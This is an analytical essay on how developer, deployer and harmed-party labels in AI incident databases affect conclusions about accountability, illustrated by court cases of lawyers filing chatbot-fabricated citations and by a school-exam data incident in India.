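# How Role Labels in AI Incident Records Shape Conclusions About Accountability

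## What is an AI incident record, and what do its role labels mean?

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system is implicated in alleged harm or near harm. For example, a self-driving car hits a pedestrian, police arrest the wrong person after a faulty face match, or a lawyer files a brief full of invented cases. Since about 2018, several organisations have collected accounts of such events so that engineers, regulators and researchers can learn from them. They followed the example of aviation, where shared accident records have helped make flying safer. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) points out that the comparison is weak in one respect, because specialist teams investigate air accidents but not most AI incidents. The people who collect accounts of AI incidents rely mainly on newspaper and trade media reports.

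An AI incident record is a database's short account of one event. It usually includes role labels for who developed the system, who deployed it and who was harmed. An editor assigns these labels by reading public allegations, but researchers count them as if they were plain facts. The editor can weigh sources but has no power to question witnesses and makes no finding of fault.

### The main collections

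The AI Incident Database is a project of the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative. It added 148 numbered incidents between May and July 2026, ending with Incident 1618 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). A research assistant gathered many of the earliest entries by opening relevant links from the first three pages of Google search results, and the maintainers ask users to treat the database as representative of "public incidents" only. Booth (2026), a reporter at TIME, called it a crowd-sourced repository of media reports, but its *About* page credits the lead editor, Daniel Atherton, with 902 new incidents and the next named contributor with 93. The page lists only two incident editors, Atherton and Sean McGregor, so the role labels depend heavily on the judgement of very few people.

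The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) automates the same kind of work. Its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor takes its data from a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day, and language models pick out the relevant events, classify them and write the summaries. The OECD warns in its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* that it does not independently verify what the articles contain. It also uses "incident" only for actual harm and calls an event that could plausibly lead to harm a "hazard", whereas the AI Incident Database counts near harm as an incident.

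The AIAAIC (AI, algorithmic and automation incidents and controversies) Repository began in June 2019 as a private project on reputational risk and later became a public resource, according to the OECD's catalogue entry *AIAAIC Repository*. It too draws mainly on news and trade media. The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes all of its incidents, about 1,600, from the AI Incident Database and uses a language model to label their risk, cause and severity, according to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, so any gap in the press coverage carries over. Classification is hard even for people. In a ten-incident pilot for the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), which did not test role labels, two expert reviewers reached only fair agreement on severity, with a weighted kappa of 0.31 (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what chance would produce).

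### From report to record

The AI Incident Database distinguishes between reports and incident records. A report is a source document, such as a news article, a court filing or a company statement. An editor uses these documents to write an incident record, or "incident ID", which consists of a title, a date, a description of about 500 characters and a set of labels. The current rules are in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026; second version, 1 October 2026), which describes the report as evidence and the record as "an editorial synthesis". One record can hold many reports. If a second newspaper covers the event, or a lawsuit follows a year later, the editor attaches the new document to the existing record.

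An event qualifies only if it is specific, involves actual harm or credible near harm, and implicates an AI system. Atherton and McGregor give editors a "but-for" test for the last condition. Editors consider whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system's action, output, omission or delegated authority. If so, they exclude the event. For example, if a company gathers employee data for an AI programme and then leaks it through badly set access controls, the event fails the test because AI played no part in the leak.

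Under the same guide, a fabricated legal citation that a lawyer catches in a private draft is normally just a product error, but it can become an incident once it reaches a court filing, because it then burdens other people. Similarly, an event counts as near harm only if something outside the system prevented the damage. This includes a case where a bank employee stops a customer from sending money to a voice-cloning scammer, but usually not one where a robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down.

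This is a deliberately low standard. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, wrote that most decisions about inclusion depend on whether someone alleges that an event meets the criteria. The but-for test also does not rank causes. The chatbot, the lawyer who pasted in a false citation and the colleague who signed without checking were each necessary for the citation to reach the judge. Atherton and McGregor accept this, and do not use "implicated" to mean that the system was solely responsible, that its developer broke the law or that anyone has proved a technical defect.

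### The four fields

Three of the four role and system fields have the word "alleged" in their names. The fourth covers technology.

| Field | What the editor enters | Typical entries |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged developer | Whoever built, trained, supplied or materially produced the AI technology | Model companies, vendors, research groups |
| Alleged deployer | Whoever selected, operated, implemented, authorised or intentionally used the system | Employers, agencies, law firms, schools, individual users, attackers |
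| Alleged harmed or nearly harmed parties | Whoever or whatever suffered the harm, or nearly did | People, groups, institutions, court proceedings, interests such as privacy |
| Implicated systems | The products, models or workflows involved | ChatGPT, chatbots, automated driving systems |

All four fields draw on one shared list of names, and a name's role depends only on the field where an editor places it. The same law firm can be a deployer in one record and a harmed party in another, or both in the same record. Editors are also supposed to pair a specific name with a general class (the firm's own name plus "Law firms") so that users can compare cases.

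Whether the developer field is filled in or left empty depends partly on how much the people involved disclosed. Atherton and McGregor forbid editors to guess the developer from market share or from the style of an output. If a lawyer admits to using "an AI tool" but never identifies it, editors should not list OpenAI as the developer, however likely it is that the tool was ChatGPT.

### Two definitions of "deployer"

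Deployer is the hardest of the three roles to assign, and its definition has changed. The October 2026 guide defines the deployer as the person or organisation that "selected, operated, implemented, authorized, or intentionally used the system" in a real-world setting. Any one of these actions is enough, so a hospital manager who approves a diagnostic tool, the contractor who installs it and the doctor who consults it could all count as deployers.

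The earlier wording, which Richards and colleagues quoted from the database's guide in 2025, instead defined the deployer as whoever was "responsible for the intelligent system when it is deployed in the real world". It likewise defined developers as those "responsible for producing either the parts or the whole intelligent system".

"Responsible" can mean in charge of something, answerable for it or to blame for it, and the old definition did not specify which. (A separate taxonomy on the AI Incident Database's site defines it as operational control.) Under the new wording, editors consider what somebody did, which is easier to check against a news story and does not require a moral judgment. The new wording also covers ordinary users. A person who types a question into ChatGPT has intentionally used it, though hardly anyone would call that person responsible for ChatGPT.

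The new version has its own inconsistency. The guide's quick definitions give the fifth verb as "intentionally used", but its detailed table of the four fields says just "used". Only the second wording covers people who rely on AI without knowing it, such as an employee who copies a figure from a summary without realizing that it was machine-written.

Records that editors labelled under the older wording mostly remain unchanged for now. Atherton and McGregor apply the current guide to new incidents and to those that an editor is actively revising, and they want any wider clean-up of old records to be a planned project with a defined scope and a log of changes. An older deployer label can therefore survive indefinitely, and someone who compares the deployers of 2023 with those of late 2026 may be comparing two different concepts. The size of the problem is unclear because the second version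 of the guide partly describes habits that editors had already formed, so some older labels may fit the new definition. A cautious reader would take an older label to mean that an editor connected the party with the use of the system, and would consult the attached reports to find out what the party did.

### Incident 541: Mata v. Avianca

In February 2022 Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked a federal court to dismiss the suit, arguing that Mata had brought it too late. Two lawyers at Levidow, Levidow & Oberman handled the reply. Steven Schwartz researched and wrote it, but he was not admitted to practise in that court, so Peter LoDuca signed and filed it.

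Judge Kevin Castel held a hearing and set out detailed findings in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023). According to those findings, the firm's legal research service gave only limited access to federal cases. Schwartz turned to ChatGPT, which he had never used before and took for a kind of "super search engine". He asked it to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit, then to "provide case law" and to "show me more cases". The chatbot made the cases up. LoDuca read the resulting document for flow and grammar, looked at none of the cases it cited, and filed it on 1 March 2023.

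Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases. In April the court ordered LoDuca to produce them. LoDuca got extra time by falsely claiming to be on vacation, and the plaintiff's lawyers then handed in excerpts that ChatGPT had generated. Schwartz had looked for the full text of one decision and failed to find it, but did not say so. The first admission came on 25 May.

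On 22 June Castel found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith. He imposed a $5,000 penalty on them and their firm jointly, and ordered them to send letters about the sanctions to Mata and to every judge falsely named as an author of the fake opinions. He saw "nothing inherently improper" in using a reliable AI tool, and wrote that matters would look quite different if the lawyers had admitted what they had done in March or April. The sanction therefore rests largely on what people did after the chatbot produced its text. The legal news site Above the Law reported that the court also dismissed Mata's suit.

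The AI Incident Database records this case as *Incident 541*, with a title, a three-sentence description, 58 attached reports and one sentence that the site generates from the role fields. That sentence reads "Alleged: OpenAI developed an AI system deployed by" Schwartz and LoDuca, "which harmed" Schwartz, LoDuca and Mata. The comparison below sets these roles beside the judge's findings.

| Party | Role in the generated sentence | Castel's findings |
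|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Developer | No finding about the company; ChatGPT fabricated the cases |
| Steven Schwartz | Deployer and harmed party | Used ChatGPT; acted in bad faith; sanctioned |
| Peter LoDuca | Deployer and harmed party | Signed without checking; acted in bad faith; sanctioned |
| Levidow, Levidow & Oberman | None | Jointly liable for its lawyers' violations |
| Roberto Mata | Harmed party | A client in his position may lose arguments based on real precedents |
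| Avianca | None | An opponent in its position wastes time and money exposing the fakes |
| The court and the judges named in the fakes | None | Lost time; possible damage to reputation |

The sentence puts OpenAI first, as the subject, and presents the system as the cause of the harm. The lawyers appear as people who "deployed" the system and were then harmed by it, and the form has no place to record signing an unread document or misleading a judge. "Deployed" also suggests a decision to put a system into service, but Schwartz had opened a public website and typed questions into it.

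LoDuca's label is doubtful. Schwartz clearly used ChatGPT on purpose, but Castel did not find that LoDuca selected, operated, implemented, authorised or used it. LoDuca's failure was vouching for a colleague's work. The old definition partly excuses the label, since he was responsible for the filing, but that is different from being responsible for an AI system. The firm, by contrast, was liable but has no label.

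The generated sentence begins with "alleged", which applies equally to every part of it, although the evidence for the parts differs a great deal. Nobody in the case disputed where ChatGPT came from, and Schwartz admitted under oath that he had used it. The claim that the two lawyers were victims has weaker support. Castel noted their embarrassment and the publicity, but did not include them in his list of those whom fake opinions harm. Readers also cannot tell from the word who made each allegation, or that a court has since ruled. Atherton and McGregor instruct editors to state admissions and formal findings directly in titles, but the generated sentence has no slot for either, so it presents even Schwartz's admission as an allegation.

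The record's date also does not follow current practice. Atherton and McGregor now tell editors to date a case like this from the defective filing, which would be 1 March 2023. Incident 541 is dated 4 May 2023, the day Castel ordered LoDuca to explain himself.

### Cause, accountability, liability and blame

Readers of a sentence like the one for Incident 541 can easily run four separate ideas together:

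- Causing harm means contributing to an event that would not otherwise have happened in the same way, as ChatGPT's inventions, Schwartz's reliance on them and LoDuca's signature all did.
- Being accountable means having to explain one's conduct and bear consequences for it, which the court required of the two lawyers and their firm and did not require of OpenAI.
- Being liable means owing a penalty or remedy under a legal rule, such as the federal rule that normally makes a law firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations.
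- Being blamed means that other people judge one to be at fault, and here the headlines attached to the record pull in opposite directions, from "Lawyer Blames ChatGPT" to "Stop Blaming ChatGPT For This Bad Brief".

A role label establishes none of the four. The developer label means that OpenAI supplied a system that passed the but-for test. This is a limited causal claim, and it leaves open whether the company did anything wrong. Atherton and McGregor make the same point about titles, which they describe as summaries, not findings "of legal liability or technical causation". Even the causal question can get two answers on one page. The same page of the AI Incident Database shows a machine-assigned label from the MIT scheme, which gives "AI" as the main cause of the risk and classes the outcome as unintentional. Castel, who looked at the conduct of the people involved, found conscious avoidance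 of the truth.

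## How do other classification schemes label the same people?

The AI Incident Database's fields are one way to classify the people in a case like Mata v. Avianca. Researchers, an intergovernmental body and a security team have built other schemes, and a person labeled a deployer in one may be missing from another. Another lawyer's case is useful for comparing the schemes because several of them already have an entry for it.

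### Incident 615: the Crabill motion

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 615* concerns Zachariah Crabill, a Colorado Springs lawyer who filed a court motion citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. According to the news reports attached to the record, he was 29 and two years out of law school when his bosses added another case to his workload in May 2023. He worked on the motion for hours before he thought to try ChatGPT. The court denied the motion, he lost his job at Baker Law Group, and a judge later suspended him for a year and a day.

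The site's generated sentence lists OpenAI and ChatGPT as developers, Crabill as the deployer, and Crabill, his client and the "Legal system" as harmed parties. Baker Law Group has no label, although one of the attached articles names it. The ChatGPT entry is odd because ChatGPT is a product, not a developer. The record for Mata v. Avianca lists only OpenAI as a developer, so a count of developer entries gives two for Crabill's case and one for Mata, although the same company supplied the same chatbot in both.

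### The schemes side by side

Some of the other schemes developed around the AI Incident Database. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, wrote an early one, which is still on the database's *CSETv0* page. Two annotators independently classified each of 100 incidents, and named the system's developer and up to three parties responsible for the system. MIT has two schemes. A language model uses the older one, a causal taxonomy, to classify the database's records by whether the main cause was a human or an AI, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it came before or after deployment. The newer one, on MIT's *AI Developer (General-Purpose AI)* page, lists seven kinds of actor, with separate entries for "AI User" and "AI Deployer".

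Other schemes are for people who file reports or design databases. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) set out 29 criteria for the OECD, which wants countries to collect reports in a compatible form. They began with 88 criteria from four existing resources, one of them the AI Incident Database, and made only seven of the 29 mandatory. In *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) proposed a schema of 30 fields, with a companion taxonomy for sectors such as telecommunications and energy.

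Two research teams derived their categories from the incidents they studied. *Existing Risks of Generative AI*, by Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, sorts 499 incidents by what failed, what harm followed and who suffered it. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) covers 202 privacy and ethics incidents from the AIAAIC Repository and lists seven "responsible entities".

VERIS, the Vocabulary for Event Recording and Incident Sharing, is a cybersecurity scheme that the American telecoms company Verizon uses in an annual report on data breaches. VERIS has no categories for AI, but people have long used it to record incidents in which employees do something wrong on a company's systems.

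In the table's last column, "own coding" marks a classification the writer made. None of the organisations concerned has made or endorsed it.

| Scheme | Question behind the labels | Does an individual user have a separate place? | Does the user's institution have one? | Incident 615 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Who built the system, who used it and who suffered harm? | No, users go in the deployer field | No, it goes in the same field | Developers: OpenAI, ChatGPT. Deployer: Crabill. Harmed: Crabill, his client, the legal system |
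| First CSET taxonomy | Who had operational control? | No | Only through its control over an operator | Own coding: OpenAI; on a wider reading also Crabill and Baker Law Group |
| MIT causal taxonomy | What was the main cause, was the outcome intended, and when did it occur? | No | No | Machine label: AI, unintentional, post-deployment |
| MIT actor list | What part does each actor play? | Yes, "AI User" | Perhaps, as "AI Deployer" | Own coding: OpenAI, general-purpose developer; Crabill, user; client, affected stakeholder |
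| OECD criteria | How did the system contribute, and which organisations built or deployed it? | Only as a type of error or as the person filing the report | It shares an optional field with the developer | Own coding: contributing factor, overreliance and user error; OpenAI |
| Agarwal and Nene | Who created the application, who deployed it and whom did the incident affect? | No | Only if it deployed the application | Own coding: OpenAI, developer; deployer unclear; Crabill, client and court, affected |
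| Li and colleagues | Who suffered harm or could have, and did they interact with the system? | Yes, if harmed or at risk | Yes, if harmed or at risk | Their coding: Crabill, end user; client, individual beyond the end user |
| *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* | Which entities were responsible? | Yes, as malicious or mistaken | Yes, as an adopting organisation | Own coding: AI algorithm and user misinterpretation; firm unclear |
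| VERIS | Whose actions caused or contributed to the incident? | Yes, as an internal "end-user" | Yes, as the organisation that suffered the incident | Own coding: Crabill, internal end-user; misuse or error |

### Control and cause

CSET's annotators listed as responsible any party that "had operational control over the AI-related system causing harm", or that controlled such a party. Whether Crabill qualifies depends on what "the system" means. If it means the model running on OpenAI's servers, only OpenAI controlled it. If it means ChatGPT as one lawyer used it for one motion, Crabill was in control, and he and his employer, Baker Law Group, would join OpenAI in filling all the available slots. The narrower reading seems more natural, since Crabill could neither alter ChatGPT nor switch it off, but the definition allows the wider one.

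This difficulty probably came up less in the incidents that CSET classified. Google is listed as the developer in 18 of them and as a responsible party in 19, and Tesla is listed in four and five. These totals are about what one would expect if companies were mostly running systems they had built themselves, although they do not prove that the two roles were assigned in the same incidents. The field is harder to fill in for a general tool, because one company usually runs the model and someone else decides what to do with its output.

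CSET also had a field called "nature of end user", in which annotators chose "expert" or "amateur" according to the audience that the system was supposed to benefit. ChatGPT is for the general public, so the entry for Crabill's case would be "amateur", even though he was a qualified lawyer.

MIT's causal taxonomy does not identify people or organisations. Its entity field records whatever the sources present as the main cause, and the machine-assigned value for Incident 615 is "AI". A human coder could defend "human" instead, because Crabill chose the tool and filed what it produced, and one of the attached headlines reads "These lawyers used ChatGPT to save time. They got fired and fined."

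MIT reports that its classifier agrees with an expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, and advises readers to treat patterns in the data as indicative only. One preset view on the same charts page has a less cautious title, "Entities responsible for severe or catastrophic incidents since 2020". The view sorts incidents by the entity field, which records the classifier's reading of what news reports presented as the main cause, so the title presents that reading as a statement about responsibility.

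### Where the user's conduct goes

The OECD's criteria are unusual in requiring information about conduct while leaving information about actors optional. Everyone who files a report must state how the AI system relates to the incident, choosing one or more options that Perset and colleagues describe and illustrate. In their example of overreliance, a physician accepts a wrong treatment suggested by a diagnostic tool, which is close to what Crabill did with ChatGPT's citations. "User error" also fits Crabill's case, since it covers people who misunderstand a system's output or lack training.

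By contrast, the field for "organisation(s) that developed and/or deployed the AI system" is a single, optional free-text box. Someone could leave it blank or write "OpenAI, Baker Law Group" without explaining which did what. There is no field for an individual user who did something wrong. "User" is one of the options for describing the submitter, so Crabill could be recorded as a user if he filed the report himself.

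Among the conduct options, overreliance and intentional misuse share one checkbox, although Perset and colleagues describe them separately and give covert surveillance with a face-recognition system as their example of intentional misuse. An analyst who counted ticks in that box would group a lawyer who trusted a chatbot with someone who spied on people. The submitter can add an explanation in free text, but then somebody has to read the explanations before counting. Another criterion, for use in an "unintended/wrongful way", has the same weakness, because it is a checkbox with a short written answer.

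Agarwal and Nene keep the familiar developer, deployer and affected party, and define the deployer as the entity "responsible for deploying the AI system". This is close to the older wording that the AI Incident Database has since replaced, and it leaves the Crabill case unsettled. OpenAI deployed ChatGPT in the ordinary sense, by making it available to the public. Crabill put it to use in a legal case. Baker Law Group would be the deployer if it had adopted ChatGPT for its staff, but the record contains no evidence that it did. Their schema does have a separate field for the name of the application, which would have given ChatGPT a proper place outside the developer field. (The AI Incident Database's implicated systems field now does the same job.)

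Li and colleagues' label "end user" describes something different from "deployer", so it does not correct it. They define a stakeholder as a human entity that suffered or could have suffered harm. They call Crabill an end user because the incident hurt him, so their label corresponds to his entry as a harmed party in the AI Incident Database. They record the conduct separately, under the failure modes "hallucination" and "improper use", and attach neither to a person.

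The category boundaries also differ. Li and colleagues put developers and deployers in one category and end users in another, which they split into individuals and organisations. The AI Incident Database separates developers from deployers and counts users as deployers. No conversion table can turn one set of labels into the other, because a "deployer" in the database might be a user or a company that built a service on someone else's model. A researcher would have to go back to the news reports to find out which.

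*Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* comes closest to separating the individual from the institution when it assigns responsibility. It has one group for end users and another for organisations that adopt AI, including those that merely "allow for the use of AI by its users". Baker Law Group would therefore belong in the second group if it let its lawyers use chatbots. The end-user group contains only "malicious human" and "user misinterpretation", the second of which describes an act rather than an entity. Crabill fits in this group, but "over-trusting AI", from the separate list of causes, describes his case better. The examples of that cause include a child protection worker who used AI to draft a custody report and did not review it properly.

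The study's analysts did not name the companies involved, explaining that they wanted to understand incidents without attributing blame. Their category name "responsible entity" works against that aim, for much the same reason as MIT's chart title. Someone who sees only the totals will naturally read them as a ranking of who was at fault.

### The employee as an insider

VERIS coders classify each actor by its relationship to the organisation that suffered the incident. Verizon's *VERIS Actors* defines external actors as those outside the organisation and its network of partners. Internal actors include employees, contractors and interns. Partners are third parties with a business relationship to the organisation, such as suppliers and hosting companies, and count as actors only if they initiated the incident. In VERIS, an "end-user" is an average employee or contractor, so the term gives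 information about a person's job, unlike in Li and colleagues' scheme.

In a worked example in VERIS's *Topic Specific Guidance*, someone carelessly loses a company laptop. The coder records an internal end-user as the actor, an error, and a laptop owned by the victim organisation. Crabill would likewise be an internal end-user. OpenAI, the supplier named first in the AI Incident Database's sentence, would probably have no entry. It had no known business relationship with Baker Law Group, and VERIS's *Threat Actors* (2014) leaves out anyone whose part was limited to a contributory error.

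The harder choice is between misuse and error. VERIS's *Threat Actions* defines misuse as using an organisation's resources or privileges in a way contrary to what it intended. This includes breaking a usage policy or using unapproved tools, even if the person meant no harm. An error is something done "incorrectly or inadvertently", excluding deliberate choices that later turn out to be unwise.

If Baker Law Group had forbidden ChatGPT or never approved it, Crabill's use of it was misuse without malice. If the firm allowed it, error is the nearest category, although an awkward one, because he used ChatGPT deliberately and only the false citations got into the motion by accident. A coder can't choose between the two categories without knowing the firm's policy, which isn't in the description or role labels of Incident 615.

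The misuse category is valuable because it lets a coder record that somebody used a tool wrongly without calling that person an attacker. It also gives the coder a reason to find out what rules the employer had set. Security teams already count AI use this way. According to National Law Review's *Shadow AI Continues to Expose Company IP* (2026), Verizon's 2026 report found that "shadow AI", employees' use of AI tools without approval, had become the third most common non-malicious insider action.

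VERIS would still be a poor replacement for the AI schemes. ASIS International quotes Verizon's definition of an incident as a security event that compromises the integrity, confidentiality or availability of an information asset. A motion that cites invented cases fits this definition only by analogy. VERIS also treats the organisation mainly as a victim. If a senior lawyer had neglected to check Crabill's work, the rule on contributory errors would probably keep that lawyer off the list of actors, and the record would understate the firm's fault. The client and the court bore much of the harm, but they are outside the organisation on which the record centres.

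### Can the schemes coexist?

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) argues that a database can usefully hold several taxonomies at once, because taxonomies of cause and of harm answer different questions and do not need to agree. It contrasts them with legal definitions of an incident, which somebody eventually has to reconcile when they differ between jurisdictions, since a company may have to report an event in one and not in the other. The AI Incident Database hosts several taxonomies partly on the assumption that reasonable people can classify the same event differently.

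The Crabill case partly supports this view, since "AI" as the main cause is compatible with "internal end-user" as the actor. A company trying to reduce invented citations would learn more from "hallucination" in Li and colleagues' coding, while a law firm writing rules for its staff would learn more from the VERIS distinction between misuse and error. Combining the two schemes into a single list of roles would lose information that one of these organizations needs.

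Agarwal and Nene object that the existing databases have incompatible structures, which makes it hard to combine their data across sectors and regions. In their comparison, the AIAAIC Repository had no field for affected parties, so anyone comparing its harmed parties with those in the AI Incident Database would first have to create the labels. Sidhu and colleagues defend having more than one taxonomy, but they also accept that inconsistent classification limits comparison.

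Suppose a researcher wants to know how often individual users were involved in incidents. Crabill counts once among the AI Incident Database's deployers, but he isn't counted under the causal label, which goes to the machine. He counts once among Li and colleagues' end users, but only because the incident hurt him. If a user's mistake harms a client and poses no risk to the user, only the client gets a stakeholder label in Li and colleagues' scheme, while the AI Incident Database would still list the user as a deployer. A higher count of "end users" in one dataset than in another could therefore mean that more people had misused AI, or that the dataset with the higher count includes actual and potential victims.

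Sidhu and colleagues note that no taxonomy hosted by the AI Incident Database covers all of its records, and the first CSET taxonomy stops at 100 records. They also point out that a technology-based taxonomy from before the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, would now put most incidents under "other". But continually revising a taxonomy to keep up with new technology, they add, breaks comparisons over time.

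The objection is right about counts, but it doesn't show that everyone should adopt one scheme. Several of the codings above could not be settled because the record lacked a fact, usually whether Baker Law Group had approved or forbidden ChatGPT, and a universal taxonomy would have had the same problem. If records held such facts, researchers could apply whichever categories suited their question and recode old incidents when the categories changed. Coders would still disagree about matters of judgement, such as the main cause.

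Even counts made under the same scheme are not comparable if the sources of reports change. In its 2024 figures, Verizon attributed 35% of breaches to internal actors, up from 20% a year earlier. The share rose partly because new contributors had begun sending in breaches that organisations were legally required to disclose. Many of these were everyday mistakes, such as sending information to the wrong person, and 73% of the internal breaches fell into Verizon's "miscellaneous errors" pattern.

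## Who is recorded as deployer when someone misuses a general tool at work or school?

The record of the Crabill motion does not show whether Baker Law Group allowed ChatGPT. Editors filling in the AI Incident Database's deployer field face the same question whenever somebody uses a general tool inside an institution. Suppose a junior employee drafts a document with a chatbot, a manager signs it unread, and the employer pays for the subscription. The employee used the system, and the employer selected or authorised it. The manager may have done none of these things. Any one of the five verbs in the current definition is enough to make someone a deployer, so an editor could list the employee, the employer or both. Whether the manager belongs on the list depends on whether signing the work counts as authorising the tool.

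Misuse also takes different forms. In deliberate misuse, a person uses the tool for something they know is wrong, such as making fake nude images of a classmate. In careless reliance, a person doing ordinary work trusts the output too much. Unapproved use breaks the institution's rules, or happens where the institution never made any. It can overlap with the other two, but an employee can also rely carelessly on an approved tool or get a good result from a forbidden one.

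The deployer field cannot record these differences, and the editors' guide only partly makes up for that. Atherton and McGregor suggest that editors view incidents as misuse, failure or security cases, and they reserve "misuse" for intentional harm. Their example of a failure is a legal drafting tool that invents legal authorities, which then reach a court. A lawyer's careless reliance on the tool is therefore classed as a system failure, and no category covers unapproved use.

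### Sullivan & Cromwell: a firm and a partner

On 9 April 2026, the Wall Street law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy court on behalf of the court-appointed liquidators of Prince Global Holdings. Nine days later, in a letter to the judge, Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) admitted that the motion contained inaccurate citations and other errors, including AI hallucinations. Andrew Dietderich, the partner who wrote the letter, said he had learned of the errors a week after the filing.

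The generated sentence for *Incident 1558* in the AI Incident Database lists the developer as "Generative AI developers" and the deployers as "Sullivan & Cromwell LLP, Andrew G. Dietderich, Law firms and Lawyers". Two of the four deployers are classes rather than named parties, and none clearly identifies the person who used the tool. Dietderich says he found out about the errors a week later, which fits a supervisor better than a user, although he could have used the tool himself and missed them. He may be listed because he co-heads the firm's restructuring group or because he signed the apology. The guide lets editors explain an unusual label in a note, but the note on this record contains only a link to the letter.

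The record has more detail about the firm, including that people had not followed its policies on AI use and citation review. Mukunda (2026), in *Sullivan & Cromwell Legal Snafu Shreds AI's Hype*, quotes the letter's reference to "comprehensive policies and training requirements governing the use of AI tools" and adds that a secondary review also failed. So somebody broke the rules while preparing the motion, and whoever reviewed it missed the errors. The deployer field lists both lapses under the firm's name.

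It is also unclear who chose the tool. The record's list of implicated systems includes a "Sullivan & Cromwell AI-assisted legal drafting workflow", which sounds like something the firm had set up. But a breach of the AI policy could mean that someone skipped required checks on an approved tool or used a tool the firm had never approved.

The Crabill record does the opposite, listing the individual and omitting the firm. One of the articles attached to it, The Washington Post's *These lawyers used ChatGPT to save time. They got fired and fined* (2023), reports that Crabill sent the motion to his boss for review before filing it. This suggests that someone at the firm had a chance to stop the filing, though it doesn't prove that the boss read the motion. No role label reflects that chance. The two records date from different years, so a change in editorial habits may explain part of the difference.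 Who spoke publicly probably matters too, since Crabill told a reporter what he had done, whereas Sullivan & Cromwell apologised as a firm.

### The Utah brief: a clerk, a signature and no policy

The AI Incident Database appears to have no record of the Utah case, which makes it a useful test of how the editors' rules would apply. According to the Utah Court of Appeals' opinion in *Garner v. Kadince* (2025), Richard Bednar and Douglas Durbano asked the court to hear an appeal for their client, Matthew Garner. Opposing lawyers found that some of the cases cited in the request were unrelated to the subject, and that one, "Royer v. Nelson", seemed to exist only in ChatGPT.

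The court ordered the two lawyers to explain themselves. They said an unlicensed law clerk at their firm had used ChatGPT to draft the petition. Bednar had signed and filed it without checking it independently, and Durbano had played no part in the drafting. Neither had known the clerk was using ChatGPT. Their firm had never discussed the subject, even informally, and had no AI policy until the court's order prompted it to adopt one.

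The clerk used ChatGPT without either lawyer's knowledge, and so presumably chose it too, but Bednar had to answer for its use. He had the duty to check because, under the court's rules, a lawyer's signature certifies a reasonable inquiry into the law. The court ordered him to pay the other side's legal fees and donate $1,000 to an organisation called "and Justice for all", and told both lawyers to refund their client. It did not penalise the clerk, and it named neither the clerk nor the firm in its opinion.

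Bednar doesn't clearly fit the current definition of a deployer. He didn't select, operate or implement ChatGPT, and he couldn't have authorised or intentionally used a tool he didn't know about. He fits only the guide's looser wording, which has "used" without "intentionally", because he unknowingly relied on the chatbot's text. The clerk fits both wordings. An editor who followed the definition strictly would list the clerk, under a general class such as "law clerks", and omit the lawyer whom the court sanctioned most heavily.

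The harder question is whether the firm's silence counts as authorisation. One could argue that it does, because the firm gave a clerk legal work, set no limits on how to do it and took the benefit. But authorising something normally means deciding to allow it, and nobody at the firm had decided anything. Treating silence as authorisation would make almost every employer whose staff have internet access a deployer. Not treating it as authorisation would also have an odd result, because the Utah firm, which had no rules, would have no label, while Sullivan & Cromwell, which had rules and training, does have one.

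The second reading seems closer to the word's ordinary meaning, but it makes the label a poor guide to how well an institution managed its staff. The clerk's use was unapproved only because nobody had considered it, and an editor would need to say this in the description, or readers might assume the clerk had broken a rule.

The machine-written summary in the OECD monitor's entry, *Utah Lawyer Sanctioned for AI-Generated False Legal Citations* (2025), covers Bednar, ChatGPT and the clerk. That is more than many short accounts would include, but the summary does not mention that there was no policy.

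### COEMPT: two systems in one field

India's Central Board of Secondary Education hired COEMPT Eduteck to help mark its school examinations on screen. The board used the company's OnMark portal to evaluate nearly 10 million answer scripts before it declared the results in May 2026, according to The Logical Indian's *CBSE Drops Coempt's Online Platform For Re-Evaluation Amid Security Concerns*. Nisarga Adhikary, a 19-year-old ethical hacker, then alleged that anyone could open scanned answer sheets and question papers in a badly configured cloud storage system, as Careers360's *CBSE says OnMark vulnerabilities contained after teen hacker flags access* reported. Adhikary separately alleged that COEMPT's quality-assurance scripts had processed students' personal information through Google's Gemini.

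The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1507* covers both work and school. It lists Google and "Large language model developers" as developers, and COEMPT, the board and the Government of India as deployers. The title begins "COEMPT Quality Assurance Engineers Allegedly Violated", but none of the role fields lists the engineers. On the database's *COEMPT Eduteck* page, which lists everything that shares an incident with the company, their work appears only as "COEMPT automation scripts", an implicated system.

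An earlier copy of the AI Incident Database page listed the same three deployers under a title that began "Google Gemini Was Allegedly Used to Process Student Data". An editor evidently moved the emphasis from the product to the people without changing the labels. The newer title also alleges that a group of employees violated students' privacy rights, whereas the record's description reports only an allegation that scripts processed personal information.

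The deployer field is a problem here mainly because it has to cover two systems. The board chose OnMark. It later dropped the portal from its re-evaluation process and moved the data to infrastructure under its own control, which suggests it had real power over how the system was used. The record contains no evidence that the board chose, approved or knew about Gemini, and it describes no act by the Government of India.

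Yet Gemini's involvement is what makes this an AI incident, since the editors' but-for test normally excludes leaks caused by ordinary access-control failures. COEMPT is the best-supported candidate for Gemini's deployer, but the support is one person's allegation. A reader who saw only the generated sentence could easily conclude that the Indian government had put schoolchildren's data through Google's model.

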